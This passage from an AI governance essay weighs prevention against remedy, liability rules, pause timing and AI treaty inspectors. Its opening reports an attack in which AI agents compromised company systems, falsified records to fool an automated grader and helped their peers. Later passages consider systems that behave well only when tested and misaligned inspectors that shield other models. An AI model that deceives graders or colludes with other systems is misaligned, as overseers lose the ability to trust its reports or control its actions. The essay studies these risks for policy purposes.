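There is a good case that the remedies worked. The known damage was limited, most of the records survived, and companies used those records to improve their monitors and test their newer models. In Anthropic's simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of the production models it tested carried out the attack.

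The incidents also made prevention politically easier. The employees' letter on pacing, Amodei's call for a slowdown and the White House Accord all followed within ten weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. Forecasts of such an attack had led to nothing similar. The June recall shows that the US government would sometimes act on a warning alone, but only one company was affected, and the government then let the models return.

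The harm stayed small partly because a large share of the agents stopped running at once early on 12 July. By that morning, every central coordinator of the attack that METR identified had stopped too. The investigators don't know why, so OpenAI's oversight shouldn't get the credit. Hugging Face cut off access the next day, but agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that.

The incidents were also less visible than the publicity suggests. Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed until August, and the company's first search missed it. About 7% of the agent records METR examined contained small falsifications. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated grader rather than people, and they left their reasoning where investigators could read it. An AI system trying to hide from its developers would have no reason to leave its reasoning readable.

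In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get." The slow response supports her concern. The attack lasted about two and a half days, but outside investigators arrived more than two weeks after it began, and California sued after 128 days. If a more capable system could do irreversible damage in two and a half days, only Hugging Face's decision to cut off access would have come soon enough to limit it.

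The later measures can still reduce the risk of the next attack if they take effect before it happens. The takeover of the internet by AI agents that Amodei feared in September could come as early as March 2027. If the European Commission opens its investigations in January, it will have about two months before then.

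## Prevention and remedy compared

After the July break-ins, companies tightened their tests and retrained their models to make another attack less likely. They could do so because the break-ins had done little lasting damage. The case for prevention starts with harms so large that no one would be able to improve the safeguards and try again.

### Harm that nobody can repair

A remedy works only if people survive the harm and still have the power to act. If a misaligned superintelligence took control, they might be dead or powerless. The AI Futures Project wants assessors to forecast a company's risk, because checking afterwards is useless when a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable.

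This matters even to people who think such a failure is unlikely. A company can still release a safe system after holding it back for a year, but it may never regain control of an unsafe one. It therefore makes sense to risk several unnecessary delays to avoid one loss of control, though how many depends on how much harm delay does.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, many from conditions that superintelligence might cure. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, launching at once gives a higher life expectancy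 than never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%.

Most of that tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%. The calculation includes only people alive today, and Bostrom leaves future generations to later work. Anyone who cares whether humanity has descendants has a much stronger reason for caution.

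Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. But comparing building AI now with never building it doesn't settle whether to wait a year. On Bostrom's assumptions, about 2.5% of people would die during a year's wait and miss the longer life AI would bring. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20%, waiting a year raises average life expectancy if it brings the risk below about 18%.

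His formula also gives the best delay. With a starting risk of 20%, it is just over three years if safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. If safety work removes only a twentieth each year, waiting isn't worthwhile. If it removes nine-tenths, the best delay is 15 months. The deaths that delay causes are therefore a good argument against waiting for decades, but a weak one against waiting for a year in which safety research makes real progress.

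Aligned superintelligence might also protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce the total risk to humanity if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined, and to increase it otherwise.

### Agreeing before anyone has won

Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that rivals can agree on rules more easily while none of them knows who will win. Such rules include promises to share the gains from AGI and limits on power. A limit on what the first holder of AGI may do protects every competitor that fears losing, but once one of them has won, the winner only loses by it. The United States, for example, already had the atomic bomb in 1946 and was content to let talks on international control of atomic energy fail.

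One weakness of this argument is that the competitors aren't equally ignorant. The American government expects to win, so it will ask for better terms than an even split. Another is that the winner would have to keep the agreement after it knew it had won. Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that AGI itself could let countries make binding commitments, which would make late bargains easier. Two countries might hand enforcement to a system that neither could alter, but each would first have to be sure the system was not secretly loyal to the other.

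A late agreement is also possible if nobody has pulled ahead. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced when dangerous systems were about to appear, neither could risk pausing alone, but both might suspend large training runs for a fixed time. Inspectors could check that the biggest data centres were idle. The opportunity to bargain therefore lasts longest in a close race and could end early if one side gets far ahead. Since nobody knows how close the race will be, rivals have good reason to settle the inspection procedures early, even if they put off the decision to pause.

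### Safety rules or damages

Making a company pay for the harm it causes is a remedy for the victims, but the prospect of paying also prevents harm. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes the ideal case. Suppose a company spends x on precautions, has an accident with probability p(x), and must then pay for the whole harm, h. It chooses x to minimise x + p(x)h. Since this is also the total expected cost to society, the company takes the right amount of care without regulation.

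The ideal case often does not hold. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four conditions that determine whether liability or safety regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

AI developers know far more about their models than officials do, and officials with poor information write poor rules, which seems to be a reason to prefer liability. But Ramakrishnan, in the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers. A company that finds a fault has created evidence for a future plaintiff. This happens in every industry, but it is worse in AI because nobody understands the most serious risks well and society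 depends on developers to study them. A rule requiring developers to investigate dangers and show outsiders what they find would be useful even if officials knew too little to tell them how to build a model.

Regulation has a clear advantage when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $1 trillion has a 2% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, and that $50 billion of safety work would halve that chance. The work would save society $100 billion on average. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so the work would save it only $10 billion on average, and it won't spend the $50 billion. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

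Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing a ruinous judgment after a disaster might become more reckless. It might develop AI faster, hoping to earn enough to survive, since a second disaster would cost it little more than the first.

Lawmakers could compel developers to buy insurance, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses. The insurer would charge for the expected loss in advance, so the company in the example would save about $100 billion in premiums by doing the safety work. The law has to require insurance because a company gains nothing by insuring losses it would never have to pay. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would have AI companies share liability, modelled on American schemes in which surviving insurers cover a failed insurer's claims. Each developer would then have a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety. Both ideas extend the range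 of harms that somebody can pay for, but no insurer or industry could compensate people for extinction.

AI companies might also avoid being sued. If a criminal uses AI to steal a woman's bank password, she may never learn that AI was involved, as *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out. Courts could make up for undetected cases by raising damages in the cases they do hear. If victims traced one theft in four to the responsible developer, the right award would be four times the harm. This works for thefts, but after a disaster it would only increase damages that the company already couldn't pay.

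The last condition, administrative cost, usually favours liability, because courts act only after someone suffers harm, while regulators must check everyone all the time. But Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives. There are also only a few frontier developers, so checking them all would cost little compared with the harm they could cause.

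For disasters, three of the four conditions favour safety rules, and the fourth, knowledge, at least favours rules that make developers investigate. The balance is different for smaller harms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes liability as reasonably well suited to many harms from new technology, but weak for governing the development of frontier models. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees and would give liability the main role, because it directly addresses the risks that developers impose on other people.

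Liability also has practical advantages. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts can judge each case in light of current technology, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. But a case can take years or decades to decide, and by then a company may have replaced the model many times. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore want liability to support regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) also finds that using both is generally best, since each makes up for some of the other's failures.

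Even a company that could pay full damages might race too fast. Under the usual rule of negligence, a company pays only if it took less than reasonable care. A developer that carefully trained ten dangerous models would owe nothing if one of them caused a disaster, so it would have little reason to train fewer. Strict liability, which makes a company pay however careful it was, would correct this. Ramakrishnan still prefers negligence because strict liability could discourage developers from releasing models that greatly benefit people who never pay for them. A law on the pace of development could limit the number of dangerous projects without making developers liable for every accident.

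### Acting on poor information

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma for anyone who tries to regulate a technology early. While the technology is young, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Legislators writing AI rules in 2017 would probably have missed chatbots and AI agents, while legislators today have to deal with companies that already sell both to millions of people. Leicht expects most early policy for superintelligence to miss the point and adds that the public easily misunderstands it.

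Collingridge's answer was to favour decisions that people can later correct. The "off switch" that Barnett and Scher propose fits this advice, because building it doesn't commit anyone to a halt. But Bostrom warns that a strong apparatus for enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism, so governments would need to limit what inspectors may see and how they may use what they learn.

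Early action also risks the false alarms that worried the Prague participants. Bostrom adds that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need one. A successful precaution can look like a false alarm too, because the disaster doesn't occur. Advocates can reduce this problem by stating beforehand what a pause is for, such as giving researchers time to finish a particular safety test.

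Geist (2016) argued in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race* that AI research had such long-standing ties to defence that an arms race was already well under way, and that researchers should help to manage it. He was writing about military AI, and that history doesn't show that a race to AGI was equally unavoidable. His advice was also partly preventive, because it could prevent some of the race's harms even if nobody could prevent the race itself. He wanted researchers to develop a security culture, monitor AI weapons and build a basis for informal diplomacy, so that governments could later reach arms-control agreements.

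### A sudden catch-up after a pause

A pause in training frontier models can be dangerous if companies continue to buy chips and improve their methods, because they can make a sudden leap when it ends. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year (an invented figure) and training methods become three times as efficient each year (the estimate behind MIRI's draft treaty). A company could then put six times as much effective computing power into its next model after a one-year pause, and 216 times as much after a three-year pause.

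Without a pause, companies would have reached the same level one step at a time, and people could have learned from each model. Bostrom adds that a very long pause might last until someone could build dangerous AI on consumer hardware, when no government could control it.

This objection is strong against a long pause that covers only training and ends all at once, but weaker against a short pause or one that governments lift in stages. The AI Futures Project calls the unused computing power "dry tinder" and worries about it mainly under long international agreements. Its AI 2040 plan therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which is meant to stop a country from using its stockpile to leap ahead if the treaty collapses. That could reduce the temptation to break the treaty, but governments would have to credibly threaten some of the most valuable equipment in the world.

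### Slowing down near the threshold

Many of these objections apply mainly to early or long delays, so some people favour advancing now and slowing down just before or after AGI. Bostrom summarises this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He distinguishes the time until a company could deploy AGI from any pause between that point and full deployment.

In Bostrom's model, safety research goes fastest at the start of the pause. Researchers no longer have to guess how the first AGI will work, because they can run it in confinement, look for faults and use it to help with their research. He assumes very rapid progress for some weeks or months, and fairly rapid progress for about another year. By then researchers have solved the easiest problems, and progress falls back to roughly its earlier rate before becoming very slow. The best pause in the model often lasts from a few months to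 a few years.

In the model, it is sometimes best to hurry towards AGI to reach this productive stage sooner. In one case, AGI would become available after five years by default, but the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years. That conclusion depends on assumed rates of safety progress, which nobody can measure before AGI exists. Amodei's view that researchers can learn much more from today's models than from those of 2023 partly supports the general pattern, but it doesn't show how large the gain will be.

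The AI Futures Project also thinks extra time is more valuable later, because as AI begins to automate its own development, moving too quickly becomes more dangerous and the AI systems available to help with safety and governance become more capable. A fixed limit on computing power for research would provide most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak, which is one reason the group would prefer a cap on risk, if assessors could make it work. The group does not share Bostrom's interest in getting to AGI faster.

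Bostrom's model also includes the risk of catastrophe only when someone launches AGI, though the July agents did their damage during tests. If AGI is dangerous as soon as it runs, part of the pause should come before it exists, while researchers study slightly weaker systems. The AI Futures Project's plan allows for this, because its strict limits would begin once AI could fully automate coding.

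The length of the pause can depend on test results instead of being fixed in advance. Bostrom models a developer that tests its system repeatedly and launches once the results are good enough. In this model, a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so if nothing changed between tests, it would pass three in a row 51% of the time. A system with a 10% risk would do so 73% of the time, and one with an 80% risk less than 1% of the time. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They would be even less informative if the system behaved well only when it recognised a test.

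### Why the late months may not be available

A plan to slow down late works only if someone can still carry it out. The AI Futures Project fears that the government might recognise the moment too late or change its mind. Leicht adds that AGI may bring so many crises at once that officials can't tell which warnings matter. The late months may therefore be the worst time to pass a law, even if AGI is best studied then.

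Competition makes the problem harder. Among the kinds of pause he considers, Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to work on safety. This kind of pause needs no new government powers and ends when a rival catches up. But a developer with a lead of only a few months would soon need its rivals to pause too, or a government to make them.

An early slowdown might use up time that the leader would need later. But because foreign governments can still steal American models, the AI Futures Project thinks that slowing development while rapidly improving security could leave the United States further ahead of China when it matters most. Whether an early slowdown shrinks or preserves the lead therefore depends on how quickly companies can improve their security.

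The opposite danger is that a pause never ends. Bostrom compares this to a person who intends to swim but keeps putting off getting into the cold water. Each day, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer, even if they meant to resume development. Competition would normally stop this, but a single international authority could keep extending the delay. With a fixed expiry date, the authority would have to justify every extension, but the pause might expire before the system was safe.

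### AI systems as inspectors

Another reason to postpone some agreements is that better AI might make them easier to verify. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help monitor arms-control treaties. The AI Futures Project says AI has an advantage over human inspectors because people can shut down an AI system and wipe its memory.

In principle, an American company could let an AI inspector with no outside connection examine its code and training records. The inspector would report only whether the company had obeyed the agreement, and the company would then erase the inspector. China would find out whether the company had complied without learning how to copy the model. This would ease the dilemma that inspections posed in 1946.

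Both governments would still have to trust the inspector. Each would want to know who had trained it, whether it had a hidden loyalty, and whether the company had shown it everything. A misaligned inspector might also protect the systems it was examining, much as the July agents helped their peers.

AI inspectors might be good at routine work before anyone could trust them with a final verdict. They could search millions of records for signs of an undeclared training run, and people could check what they found. Governments can start that work now, without AGI. A plan that relies on a fully trustworthy inspector would have to wait until people had solved much of the alignment problem, and by then they would have less need for the agreement.

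### Twelve months, placed three ways

An illustrative calculation shows how the value of late months compares with the chance of losing them. Suppose a government can try to delay AI development by twelve months in total, and that all the following numbers are invented:

- Each month of early delay reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points.
- Each of the first six months of late delay reduces it by 2 points, and each of the next six by 1 point.
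- The government has an 80% chance of enforcing an early delay. Its chance of enforcing a late one is uncertain.

Twelve months of early delay would reduce the risk by 6 points if the government enforced it. The chance of enforcement is 80%, so the expected reduction is 4.8 points. Twelve months of late delay would reduce the risk by 18 points if enforced. With six months of each, the early delay would reduce the risk by 3 points and the late delay by 12, if both were enforced. The table shows the expected reduction for three probabilities of enforcing the late delay.

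| Placement of the delay | 50% chance | 30% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months early | 4.8 points | 4.8 points | 4.8 points |
| Twelve months late | 9.0 points | 5.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Six months early and six late | 8.4 points | 6.0 points | 3.6 points |

The best plan depends on the chance of enforcing the late delay. Above 40%, the government should save all twelve months for the end. Between 20% and 40%, it should split them. Below 20%, it should use them all early, even though each early month does much less good.

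The table is biased toward the late plan because it treats twelve late months as no harder to enforce than six. With a lead of seven to nine months over China, the United States could perhaps manage six months alone, but a full year would probably require Chinese cooperation. If there is a 50% chance of enforcing six late months, twelve late months are better than the split only when the chance of enforcing all twelve is above 47%.

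Using some of the months early can also change the chance of enforcing the rest later. The AI Futures Project expects early pacing to set a precedent and give officials practice, while Bostrom worries that a premature pause would make people less willing to accept another. In the first column, the split becomes the best plan if the early half raises the chance of enforcing the late half from 50% to more than 55%. If it lowers that chance to 40%, the split is worth 7.2 points, and keeping all twelve months for later is clearly better.

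The early half could instead be a pilot that reserves 5% of each company's computing power for published safety research. It would still give auditors that practice, at much lower cost than a six-month halt, and would be less likely to look like a false alarm if AGI took longer than expected.
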